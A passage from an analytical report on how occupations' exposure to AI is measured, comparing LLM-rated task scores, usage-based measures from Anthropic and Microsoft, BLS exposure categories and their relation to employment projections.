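By November 2026, when Mouchel and colleagues published their study, AI systems could operate web browsers and office software and carry out multi-step work. In the 2023 ratings, a task that needed these abilities would usually have counted as E2, because someone still had to build the software to provide them. The same task might now be E1. A 2023 score can therefore be out of date even if the raters judged every task correctly at the time.

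Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, tried to measure how exposure rises as AI improves. They described five stages of AI, from machine learning before ChatGPT to agents that complete whole projects with little supervision. For every task in O\*NET, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what percentage of it AI could do at each stage. The estimate for customer service representatives rose from about 50% with early LLMs to over 80% with models that can reason step by step. But both rating models came out in 2024, so their answers about agents were largely predictions from a written description.

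Mouchel and colleagues re-rated 18,796 tasks with seven AI models, using a rubric that describes an AI agent of 2026. Six of the seven put more tasks in the directly exposed class than GPT-4 did in 2023. But the newer models rated only 12% to 24% of tasks as exposed if AI could process images or had extra software that does not exist yet, compared with 41.4% for GPT-4.

Whether exposure has gone up since 2023 therefore depends on how much weight the second class gets. The table shows how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. The 2026 column averages the seven models' scores with equal weight and leaves out the adjustment for recorded use of Claude that Mouchel and colleagues make in another version.

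| Weight on tasks that need extra software or images | Workers above 0.5, 2023 ratings | Workers above 0.5, 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict) | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.5 (middle) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 (broad) | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The number of highly exposed workers has more than doubled by the strict score but fallen by a third by the broad one. The right weight depends on whether the reader wants to know about AI that people can use today or about what companies might build, so data can't settle it. For a projection that ends in 2035, software that doesn't exist yet seems too important to leave out, but including it makes the score depend heavily on guesses.

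The comparison also can't isolate the progress of AI, because the raters, the rubric and the instructions all changed at once. The instructions alone had a large effect. When the models got only the rubric and basic descriptions of the work, the average task scored 0.465, compared with 0.348 in the 2023 ratings. The average fell to 0.311 when they also got news and research passages, facts about working conditions and instructions to break each task into steps. The raters were also fairly small models, which may have underestimated what larger systems can do.

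Some occupations' scores changed a lot. In the version adjusted for Claude use, the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and the score for market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. Someone comparing a BLS projection with the 2023 score for one of these occupations could reach the opposite conclusion using the 2026 score.

### Where the scores agree and where they don't

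Theoretical scores from different periods can flag different workers. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) notes that earlier measures of automation flagged low-paid workers in repetitive jobs, while newer ones flag analysts, administrators and managers. The index in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) is closely correlated with the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues but negatively correlated with Frey and Osborne's score and with Felten's. Cohere also reports that some scores are weakly or even negatively correlated with each other.

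Other comparisons show closer agreement between scores. Eloundou and colleagues found that earlier technology scores, together with wages, accounted for 60% to 72% of the variation in their own scores. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which scores occupations by how well AI could learn their tasks through trial and error, reports a correlation of about 0.92 with beta. The correlation drops to about 0.4 when the comparison covers only tasks that pass a screen for physical work.

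That drop suggests that much of the agreement comes from the easy distinction between office work and manual work. Nearly any rater will say that an LLM can do more for an accountant than for a roofer, and this alone produces a high correlation across all occupations. Some drop was to be expected, since correlations usually shrink when the range of jobs narrows. The scores agree much less about how occupations rank within office work, which is what people need to know when they compare accountants with paralegals or programmers.

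Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites a 2025 comparison by Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale. Many occupations in the comparison rank differently on theoretical exposure than on recorded use. Several clerical occupations, for example, rank high on potential exposure but low on current use.

### Changing the AI that does the rating

AI models can score thousands of tasks cheaply, but the scores depend on the model. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models score the same tasks using Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement on the labels was as low as 57%.

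Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the comparison covered GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Their estimates of the share of an average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%. Yin describes these figures as shares of occupations in an IZA World of Labor opinion piece, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), but the 3.6-fold gap in average exposure fits the university's description better. One model rated 3% of occupations as high-risk, and another rated 51% as high-risk. The Financial Times column *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reported that economists were 10% exposed according to GPT-4, just over 50% according to GPT-5 and 80% according to Claude.

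Some of the gap between GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores could reflect real progress in AI. A newer model's training data includes text about what newer AI can do, which may affect its answers even if the rubric describes an older system. But progress can't explain why Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower, because both models came out in 2025. The choice of model also affects research that uses the scores. Yin and colleagues found that it could change the estimated effect of AI on employment in US counties from negative to positive, although the positive estimate was not statistically significant.

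In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to rate 44 general work activities in each of 25 groups of British occupations. They weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their jobs. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model, but the models' rankings correlated strongly, with all correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. By contrast, Yin said the rankings in the US study barely correlated.

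The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues used the original rubric, which requires the rater to choose one label for each task. Henseke and colleagues asked for a probability for each label, so that ratings could reflect uncertainty about borderline cases. When they also tried the original rubric, the same model's ratings under the two rubrics had an agreement of only 0.57. The activities in their study also ranged from writing long documents to using physical strength, and such a wide range makes it easier to get similar rankings.

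Henseke and colleagues also measured which changes affect the ranking most. A reliability of 1 would mean that two ratings put all the activities in the same order:

| What changed | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing but chance, same model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.96 |
| Nothing but chance, same model (GPT-4o) | 0.89 |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.85 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
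| Company that made the model | 0.76 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.75 |

Different versions of a model from the same company can rank jobs quite differently, so getting nearly the same ranking from five runs of one model doesn't show that the score is reliable. Averaging over all nine models raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96.

The number of jobs counted as exposed is much less stable than their ranking. Henseke and colleagues counted a task as exposed if AI could save a quarter of the time it takes. When they raised this threshold to half, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the ranking of workers' jobs hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.91. The percentage of jobs that are highly exposed therefore means little unless the threshold and the rater are stated. Rankings averaged over several models are safer, and any rule for turning a score into a number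 of jobs would have to be set separately for each version of the score.

Averaging can't remove errors that all the models share. Henseke and colleagues split each rating into four parts:

rating = true exposure + shared error + the model's own error + chance

With more models, the last two parts tend to cancel out, but the shared error stays. If all nine models were trained on the same articles about AI replacing paralegals, they may all rate paralegals too high, and their agreement would look like accuracy. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* cites its high correlation with earlier AI ratings as evidence for its method, but shared error could produce the same correlation.

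In an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi proposed giving raters outside evidence instead of relying on their prior assumptions. When they tried this in their November study, the evidence and other added instructions lowered the scores but did not improve the ranking of tasks. They also checked the ratings against a separate classification of tasks as physical or non-physical. Given one task of each kind, the 2026 ratings with added evidence scored the non-physical task higher about 89% of the time, compared with 82% for the 2023 ratings. This check was not fully independent of AI, because GPT-5 had classified the tasks, although researchers had compared its method with human judgments. It also tests only whether scores distinguish desk work from physical work, not whether they rank desk jobs correctly against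 each other.

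## Scores based on recorded use of AI

Records of what people do with AI avoid some of the guesswork in theoretical ratings. If thousands of people already use a chatbot to write database queries, nobody has to judge whether it could help with that task. But each set of records comes from one company's customers, who do a different mix of work from the US labor force. The two observed measures in the BLS exposure categories come from Anthropic and Microsoft, which handle their records differently.

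### How Anthropic builds observed exposure

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines O\*NET's task lists with the 2023 ratings and with records of Claude use from August and November 2025. The records include conversations on Anthropic's chatbot site (Claude.ai) and requests that other companies' software sends to Claude through an application programming interface (API). A classifier assigns each conversation to the O\*NET task it most resembles. When several tasks are nearly identical, Massenkoff and McCrory split the count among them.

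Mouchel and colleagues write the score for a task as a product of three numbers:

task score = F × U × W

- F is 1 if the 2023 ratings give the task at least 0.5, and 0 if they call it unexposed.
- U is 1 if the records contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task, and 0 otherwise.
- W is a weight between 0.5, for use that only assists a worker, and 1, for fully automated use.

The 100 uses are about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies roughly 4 million records in all. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes, which Massenkoff and McCrory asked Claude to estimate.

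Take the invented occupation from the last section, with five tasks that take equally long. Suppose that people use Claude to automate one of the tasks, use it as an assistant for another, and hardly use it for the other three:

| Task | 2023 rating | Recorded use at work | Theoretical score (beta) | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot alone | Automated | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Chatbot alone | Assists a worker | 1 | 0.5 |
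| 3 | Needs extra software | Too little to count | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Needs extra software | Too little to count | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | Unexposed | Too little to count | 0 | 0 |
| Occupation | | | 3/5 = 0.6 | 1.5/5 = 0.3 |

Beta gives half weight to tasks that need extra software, while observed exposure gives half weight to tasks that workers still do with Claude's help. If companies built the software for task 3 and automated it, its observed score would be 1, twice its theoretical score, beta. An occupation's observed exposure could therefore exceed its beta, although Anthropic's chart presents beta as the area that use will grow to fill.

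The feasibility test also ties the measure to the AI of early 2023. If the 2023 raters judged a task unexposed, its observed score stays at zero however often people use Claude for it. So far this excludes only 3% of Claude use, but it could exclude more as AI takes on work that the raters thought it couldn't speed up.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involved a judgment call, including how much use counts as significant and how much more weight to give automation than assistance. They tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. The percentages are less certain, since a lower threshold for significant use would add tasks to the total.

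### What the scores show

Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, compared with 33% for computer and mathematical occupations as a group. Customer service representatives come next at 70%, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and data entry keyers have 67%. Occupations with no coverage, such as cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and dishwashers, employ 30% of workers.

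The 75% means that tasks filling at least 75% of a programmer's time each appear in at least 100 records, the number needed to count. Further use makes no difference unless it changes the balance between automation and assistance. The figure doesn't measure how many programmers use Claude or how much of each task they give it, so it doesn't mean that Claude does three-quarters of their work.

A score of zero is even harder to interpret. Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6% of the tasks they could match had a score above zero. Some of the rest are tasks that nobody does with AI, but others may be too rare to reach 100 records, or people may do them with a different AI product. Lawyers, for example, may use specialized legal AI services, which don't appear in Anthropic's data.

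The half weight for assistance matters little. The average score across all matched tasks was 0.067, and 7.6% of them scored above zero, so the average weight of a covered task was about 0.88 (0.067 / 0.076). Most covered tasks therefore count as largely automated, and the choice of threshold probably affects the totals more than the weight does.

Usage data adds information that the theoretical ratings lack. Among tasks that the 2023 ratings call feasible, only about one in seven had enough recorded use in the sample that Mouchel and colleagues tested. The ratings were almost no help in identifying those tasks. When a feasible task with recorded use was compared with one without, the used task had the higher rating about 54% of the time (counting ties as half), against 50% expected by chance.

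*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) builds a different score from similar records. It estimates how exposed each task is on average, whereas Anthropic counts the tasks that pass a threshold. Its Claude score resembles Anthropic's but has a higher mean. After averaging in ChatGPT data, it puts the mean exposure of an occupation at 23.6%.

### Microsoft's Copilot measure

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analyzed US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot. Their approach differs from Anthropic's in several ways:

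| | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Claude.ai and API traffic, August and November 2025 | About 100,000 Copilot conversations, January to September 2024 |
| What a conversation matches | One of about 18,000 tasks | Every relevant one of 332 work activities |
| Minimum use | 100 records, or 0.0025% of traffic | 0.05% of recorded activity |
| Personal use | Excluded | Included if it resembles a work activity |
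| What raises the score | More automated use | More completed tasks and a broader contribution |
| Must the 2023 ratings call it feasible? | Yes | No |

(A second set of 100,000 conversations, in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, served to check whether Copilot had actually helped.)

Tomlinson and colleagues chose broad activities because they didn't know users' occupations. About 30 occupations have tasks that involve programming, and one can rarely tell from a conversation about code which of them the user belongs to. Their method counts the conversation toward all of these occupations, while Anthropic's assigns it to a single task.

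The Copilot scores also separate what the user wants to do from what the AI does. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while Copilot's action is to train someone to use it. The goal is evidence that AI can assist office workers, and the action is evidence that it can do some of a trainer's work. In 40% of conversations, the user's goals and Copilot's actions had no activities in common.

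For each side, the score adds up the covered activities of an occupation:

score = w₁c₁s₁ + w₂c₂s₂ + …

where w is the activity's share of the occupation's work, c is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the user's task, and s is the share in which it showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. AI models judged both c and s. The final score is the average of the two sides. Interpreters and translators ranked highest, at 0.49. Copilot users often did 98% of their work activities, with 88% completion and sufficient scope in 57% of conversations, and 0.98 × 0.88 × 0.57 is about 0.49.

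Some other results are less convincing. Passenger attendants ranked third, at 0.47, and restaurant hosts and hostesses scored 0.37, slightly above web developers at 0.35. Attendants and hosts give people information, as Copilot constantly does, but they usually do it in person and alongside physical work. The scores would have the same problem with the casino cashier and the online merchant from the start of this report, because executing financial transactions is one of the 332 activities. Microsoft's final measure, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics used, also accounts for whether a task is physical.

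Personal use may distort the score too, because a question about buying running shoes can look like the work of a purchasing agent. Anthropic (2026) classed about 35% of weekday conversations with Claude as personal, and just under half of weekend ones. Copilot's users may have been similar, and they often wanted help with activities such as buying things and playing sports.

Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using their score only to compare occupations, because the percentages depend on how much use an activity needs to count as covered. With a threshold of 1% of all use, almost no US workers would have half of their work covered, but with a threshold of 0.01%, almost all of them would. The ranking of occupations changes little with the threshold. Anthropic's 33% for computer work and its 30% of workers with no coverage also depend on a threshold.

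BLS avoids this problem by converting each score to a percentile rank and averaging the two. An occupation that ranks above 90% of others on Anthropic's measure and 50% on Microsoft's gets a combined score of 0.7. But percentile ranks can't correct errors in the ordering caused by workers missing from the records.

### Who the records come from

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compared the work in Claude's records with the jobs that Americans hold. The table shows some of the largest differences in data from February 2026, with the API as the enterprise channel:

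| Occupational group | Share of US jobs | Share of Claude.ai conversations | Share of Claude API use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

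Yin and Ogut divide an occupation's share of conversations by its share of jobs to get a ratio, ψ. For computer and mathematical occupations on Claude.ai, ψ is 32.3/3.4, or 9.5. For food preparation it is 0.08. They then describe a usage score as:

recorded exposure = ψ × true exposure + task selection + noise

Task selection is the difference between what an occupation's AI users do with AI and the work people in that occupation do as a whole. Collecting more conversations reduces the noise but not the other distortions, because the new conversations come from the same kinds of users.

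Yin and Ogut ran the same employment study repeatedly, changing only the exposure score. The study used 13.1 million responses to a large US household survey from 2015 to 2024 to compare how employment changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations. With exposure scores based on Claude.ai data from December 2024, an increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a typical gap between occupations) was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points. With data from February 2026, the fall was 0.22 points, 1.9 times as large.

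Both estimates describe the same workers in the same years, so the true effect of AI can't explain the difference. Yin and Ogut attribute it mainly to changes in who used Claude, including changes after the programming tool Claude Code launched in 2025. Both estimates used raw shares of conversations. When Yin and Ogut instead applied a version of Anthropic's formula to five releases of Claude data, the estimated fall ranged only from 0.08 to 0.12 points. Anthropic's measure therefore seems more stable over time than the headline result suggests.

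The estimated effect on employment even changed direction between the consumer and enterprise data. Under Anthropic's formula, Claude.ai data showed employment falling by 0.08 to 0.10 points, while API data showed it rising by 0.02 to 0.06. Yin and Ogut argue that only the users differ, because both channels run on the same models and use the same classifier. But API customers also write software that calls Claude automatically, so the kind of use differs too. The evidence for opposite effects is also fairly weak, because none of the API estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero, and both channels showed falls when raw conversation shares were used.

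None of these figures is a reliable estimate of AI's effect on employment. For six of the ten scores Yin and Ogut tested, employment trends in more and less exposed occupations already differed before 2022. The study is better evidence that the choice of usage data can change the results.

### Reweighting to the workforce

Yin and Ogut correct each occupation's score by dividing it by ψ, the occupation's share of conversations divided by its share of jobs. Suppose occupation A scores 0.6 and accounts for 10% of conversations but only 2% of jobs. Its ψ is 5, so its corrected score is 0.12. Occupation B scores 0.1 and accounts for 1% of conversations and 2% of jobs. Its ψ is 0.5, so its corrected score is 0.2, which ranks it above A.

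The correction changed the real ranking a lot. Statistical assistants fell 340 places and customer service representatives rose 145. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers became the most exposed occupations. In the employment study, the estimated fall for Anthropic's measure shrank from 0.14 points to 0.01 (93%), and for Microsoft's from 0.19 to 0.11 (42%). Yin and Ogut expected a smaller correction for Microsoft's measure because Copilot's mix of work is closer to the workforce's. Reweighting also removed 45% of the association between Anthropic's measure and the BLS projections.

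These reductions probably overstate the bias in Anthropic's measure. Dividing by ψ makes sense if a score rises in proportion to use, and Yin and Ogut describe Anthropic's score as weighted by conversation shares. But in the formula that Mouchel and colleagues give, use beyond the first 100 records adds almost nothing. Heavy use by programmers helps their tasks reach the threshold, but it doesn't multiply their score by nine. Dividing the 33% for computer and mathematical work by 9.5 would give about 3.5%, which is implausibly low for the occupations that use AI most.

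Some of the imbalance in the records is real. In a survey of workers from late 2024 that Yin and Ogut cite, 48% of people in computer and mathematical jobs had used generative AI at work in the past month, more than in any other group, compared with 12% in a combined group that includes food preparation. That fourfold gap is far smaller than the gap in Claude's records, so the gap in the records is partly bias. But a correction that treats all of it as bias also removes real differences in adoption. It also tends to raise the scores of large occupations relative to small ones, because a bigger share of jobs means a smaller ψ. If a score consisted only of conversation shares, dividing by ψ would simply rank occupations by size.

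Reweighting can't correct for task selection either. A paralegal who uses Claude might use it only for summaries, and no survey records workers' time on O\*NET's tasks in enough detail to show how typical that is. Yin and Ogut assume that this bias runs in the same direction as the bias between occupations and doesn't reverse the order of the original and corrected estimates. If they're right, the true effect lies between those estimates, a fall of 0.01 to 0.14 points for Anthropic's measure. The assumption can't be tested with current data. Reweighting also can't change an occupation's score of zero, because zero divided by any ψ is still zero.

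### What usage records can't show

Usage records are good evidence of how people use an AI system, and they are larger and more frequent than any survey. They contain little information about who those people are. The classifier infers an occupation from the content of a conversation, so when a shop owner asks Claude to build a website, the conversation is counted as web development.

Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, begun in April 2026, suggests that such mismatches are common. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. For computer and mathematical occupations, both shares were about 30%. The mismatch also weakens Yin and Ogut's correction, because ψ compares the jobs people hold with the kinds of work they ask about, and that work may belong to someone else's job.

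Even the match to a task can be poor. Yin and Ogut cite research by Bick and colleagues in which more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were assigned to the task of editing written materials or documents, but only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list this task. Most people who edit documents work in occupations for which O\*NET doesn't list editing.

Usage records omit people who don't use the system and work that has moved elsewhere. Suppose a company uses Claude to answer customers' questions. The records look the same whether it laid off its customer service staff, kept them for harder questions, or had never answered those questions before. If the company then switches to another AI supplier, the work disappears from Anthropic's data, and observed exposure for customer service might fall even if the company never rehires anyone.

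Anthropic changed how it collects usage data for its June 2026 report. It now samples conversations continuously, rather than from a single week as in earlier reports, and gives more attention to Claude Code and Cowork, products in which Claude works for long periods with little supervision. The report used the existing observed exposure measure and gave no new coverage figures for occupations. Survey respondents said AI could do more of their work than the measure implied. Anthropic suggests this is partly because the survey reached people who use AI more than others in their occupation.

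The newer products could raise future scores even if people use AI for the same tasks. A typical chat or Cowork user goes back and forth with Claude 13 times to produce a blog post, while a typical Claude Code user gives a single instruction. If users shifted from the first way of working to the second, the task's weight in the March formula would rise from half toward full.

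## How far the scores and the projections disagree

Across all occupations, exposure scores poorly predict projected growth. The 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues do not correlate with the 2024–34 projections. Scores based on recorded use of AI correlate weakly, some positively and others negatively. For particular occupations, the scores and projections can conflict sharply, with high exposure alongside strong projected growth or low exposure alongside weak projected growth.

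### The strength of the correlation

Massenkoff and McCrory fitted a straight line relating observed exposure to BLS's projected growth for 2024–34, giving more weight to occupations with more workers. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of additional exposure. At that rate, an occupation with 75% exposure, such as computer programmer, would grow 4.5 points less over the decade than one with none. BLS projected total growth of 3.1%, so a 4.5-point reduction would turn average growth into a decline.

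But most occupations are far from the line. Yin and Ogut report the same result as 0.70 points less growth for each standard deviation of exposure. Dividing that by the standard deviation of projected growth gives the correlation. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics projections for 2025–35, the averages for the 22 major groups have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, and detailed occupations vary more. If the 2024–34 round had a similar spread, the correlation was no stronger than about −0.2, and observed exposure accounted for less than 4% of the variation in projected growth. Anthropic's chart of the result doesn't show this scatter because it averages the occupations into 25 bins.

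A few large occupations may also account for much of the slope. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that BLS projects 18% growth for home health and personal care aides between 2025 and 2035, or 847,300 more jobs. That implies about 4.7 million aides in 2025, most of whose work is physical. An occupation that large tilts the line toward higher growth at lower exposure, although it is growing mainly because of an aging population and demand for care at home.

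### Different scores, different directions

Yin and Ogut repeated the analysis after reweighting the score to match the workforce, the correction described in the last section. The association fell from 0.70 to 0.38 points. Yin and Ogut treat these figures as the two ends of a range for AI's effect on employment, but the regression's outcome is a BLS projection, so the range can only show how closely BLS's expectations follow exposure. The lower figure may also be too low, since the correction probably removes some real differences in AI use.

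They then replaced Anthropic's score with other measures and kept everything else the same:

| Measure of AI exposure or use | Difference in projected 2024–34 growth per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | −1.50 points |
| Anthropic's observed exposure | −0.70 points |
| Anthropic's observed exposure, reweighted | −0.38 points |
| Workers' own reports of using AI at work | +1.67 points |
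| ChatGPT conversations | +1.74 points |

The ChatGPT estimate is the least convincing of these because OpenAI's public data gives only the share of conversations for each major occupational group, so it counts programmers and data scientists together. Yin and Ogut also warn that the replacement measures are mostly raw shares of conversations, so they don't measure quite the same thing as Anthropic's score.

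In the survey, occupations where more people say they use AI tend to have higher projected growth. This result is harder to dismiss because it comes from workers rather than one company's customers, and its standard error of 0.46 points makes chance an unlikely explanation.

Whether a score correlates positively or negatively with projected growth probably depends on which kinds of desk work it ranks highest. BLS expects computer occupations to grow and office and administrative support to shrink. A score will therefore tend to have a positive correlation if it puts programmers and data scientists at the top, and a negative one if it puts clerks and customer service representatives there.

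### Exposed jobs with and without degrees

Education separates these two kinds of desk work fairly well. Horrigan (2025), in *Workforce in Flux*, sorted occupations into three exposure groups and added up BLS's projected job changes for 2023–33. Horrigan is president of the Upjohn Institute, which studies employment. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* explains that the groups reflect the importance and intensity of 16 tasks that AI could affect. Dividing the projected changes by employment in 2023 gives these growth rates:

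| Exposure | Bachelor's degree or higher | Some college or associate's degree | High school or less | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest | 7.4% | 2.4% | −1.5% | 1.5% |
| Middle | 7.8% | 5.9% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Lowest | 4.1% | 8.3% | 3.3% | 3.7% |

(The columns show the education that an occupation typically requires. Horrigan's slides say that the most exposed graduate occupations will grow by "14%", but that is their share of all net new jobs.)

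Among occupations that require a degree, the most exposed have higher projected growth than the least exposed. Among those that require high school or less, the most exposed are projected to shrink and the least exposed to grow. These opposite patterns offset each other, so the correlation across all occupations is close to zero. The most exposed group has the slowest projected growth overall mainly because 19.1 million of its 34.9 million workers are in occupations that require no college.

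The exact rates depend on an unusual exposure measure. It ranks heavy truck drivers, couriers and tool and die makers among the most exposed occupations, which a score based on language models probably would not do. The table also covers only 137 million of the 168 million jobs that BLS counted in 2023.

### How BLS builds its exposure categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics exposure categories of August 2026 combine five measures. Earlier sections described four of them: the ability score by Felten and colleagues, the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and the usage measures from Anthropic and Microsoft. For the fifth, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, apply Eloundou's rubric to O\*NET's tasks.

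BLS combined them in four steps:

1. It converted each score to a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a strictly lower score. Eloundou and colleagues published six versions of their score, so BLS ranked occupations on all six and took the median rank.
2. It filled gaps by predicting the missing ranks from the other measures and the occupation's major group. This affected 75 occupations and 211 of the 4,155 ranks.
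3. It took the median of the three theoretical ranks, and separately the median of the two observed ranks, which is the same as their average.
4. It used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases, to sort occupations into four categories according to these two medians.

Suppose an occupation has theoretical ranks of 0.30 (Felten), 0.80 (Eloundou) and 0.90 (Eisfeldt), and observed ranks of 0.90 (Anthropic) and 0.50 (Microsoft). Its theoretical median is 0.80 and its observed median is 0.70, so the algorithm would put it in the same category as occupations with similar medians.

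The Felten score has limited influence on the result. The median of three numbers always lies between any two of them, so in this example it must be between the other two ranks, 0.80 and 0.90, whatever the Felten rank is. Those two ranks come from the same 2023 rubric, and Anthropic's measure also depends on Eloundou's ratings, so an error in the rubric's rating of an occupation can affect three of the five measures.

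Percentile ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. Near the top, two occupations with very different coverage may have similar ranks.

BLS warns that the categories are not forecasts. Employment in a "high" or "very high" occupation won't necessarily fall, and a "low" occupation isn't necessarily safe from future technology. The top category contains 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, according to TechInformed. Among them, BLS expects customer service representatives to lose 141,800 jobs by 2035 but expects the number of web developers to rise.

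### Occupations where the two conflict

The clearest conflicts are occupations with high exposure and fast projected growth, or with low exposure and a projected decline. The table includes some figures from earlier rounds, so it also gives the projected growth of total employment in the same round:

| Occupation | Exposure | Projected growth | Growth in all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuaries | Among the highest on Anthropic's measure | At least 19.0% (2024–34) | 3.1% |
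| Personal financial advisors | Very high (BLS category) | 17.1% (2023–33) | 4.0% |
| Financial and investment analysts | Among the highest on Anthropic's measure | 9.5% (2023–33) | 4.0% |
| Food preparation workers | Little recorded AI use in their occupational group | −3% (2025–35) | 3.5% |

The figure for actuaries comes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) article, and those for financial advisors and analysts come from *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*. Nordqvist reports that BLS expects fewer food preparation workers because businesses are buying more ingredients that are already washed, cut or seasoned. An AI exposure score cannot reflect that change. BLS expects the number of restaurant cooks, who work in the same kitchens, to rise by 12.1%.

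The scores and projections can also disagree about whole occupational groups. BLS projects that employment will fall 1.5% in farming, fishing and forestry and 0.4% in production, although both groups consist largely of physical work that language models can't do.

In many other occupations, the score and the projection agree. Data entry keyers, for example, have high coverage on Anthropic's measure and a steep projected decline. Plumbers score low on most measures, and BLS projects 7% growth for plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters.

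Some disagreements have shrunk as BLS has revised its projections. For software developers, the gap between projected growth and the average for all occupations fell from 12.7 percentage points in the 2024–34 round to 6.7 in the next round. For customer service representatives, the gap hardly changed, going from 8.6 points below average to about 8.5.

The choice of score also affects which occupations belong on the list. Nordqvist cites a February 2026 comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, in which seven exposure measures consistently showed minimal exposure for plumbers but varied more for occupations near the top. Actuaries, for example, are near the top of Anthropic's ranking, but much larger occupations took the top places when Yin and Ogut reweighted it. A conflict between a score and a projection is therefore more reliable when the score is low.

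### Whether agreement confirms either number

A high exposure score and a projected decline in the same occupation can seem to confirm each other. Massenkoff and McCrory make this inference cautiously. They call the BLS projections "independently derived" and say that the slight correlation provides "some validation" of their measure.

But the projections are not fully independent of the scores, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses exposure scores to choose which occupations to research. According to *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a BLS poster about its methods, staff first used the Felten scores and later the Eloundou scores. A high score therefore made BLS more likely to consider AI's effect on an occupation at all. Anthropic's measure also depends on the Eloundou ratings.

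For example, a high score could have led BLS to study customer service, find that chatbots could handle simple inquiries, and lower its projection. The score and the projection would then agree partly because the score had influenced the projection. BLS might never have given the same attention to an occupation that AI threatened just as much but that scored low.

This circularity is probably not the main reason for the negative correlation. The scores influenced which occupations BLS studied, but they didn't determine its conclusions. BLS studied software developers, for example, and projected strong growth. If choosing occupations by their scores were enough to create a correlation, the Eloundou score should be correlated with the projections, and it isn't. Microsoft's measure doesn't use the Eloundou ratings, yet it is about twice as strongly associated with lower projected growth as Anthropic's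 measure is.

Older automation may be a more important common cause. BLS says on the poster that automation has been a key factor in many business and office occupations for years, and that it expects AI to speed this up in some of them. Earlier software could automate the handling of digital text more easily than other work, and so can a language model. BLS could therefore project a decline in such an occupation from past trends alone, and the exposure score would match that projection even if AI had played no part.

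The same problem arises when people use the projections to interpret exposure. The Upjohn Institute says that many exposed occupations are expected to grow "as AI augments rather than replaces workers". But the expected growth comes from BLS, which has already made its own judgments about AI and demand, so it can't serve as evidence that those judgments are right. Researchers also present their work to BLS. The Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026) describes a talk to about 260 BLS staff. The institute announced the talk on August 6, probably too late to affect the projections published three weeks later, but the research could influence future rounds.

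To separate these explanations, one could compare today's scores with projections BLS completed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If the correlation were just as strong, older trends would be the likely cause. If it appeared only in later projections, BLS's research on AI would be a better explanation. Testing whether the scores can predict employment would still require comparing them with the number of jobs occupations actually gained or lost.

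## Why employment can grow in a highly exposed occupation

To estimate a change in employment from an exposure score, we need at least five more numbers: how much of the exposed work people do with AI, how much time this saves, labor's share of the cost, how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and how fast demand is growing for other reasons.

### From a score to a change in jobs

Start with the labor needed to produce one unit of output, such as one tax return. AI reduces it by a fraction d:

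d = exposed share of the work × adoption × time saved

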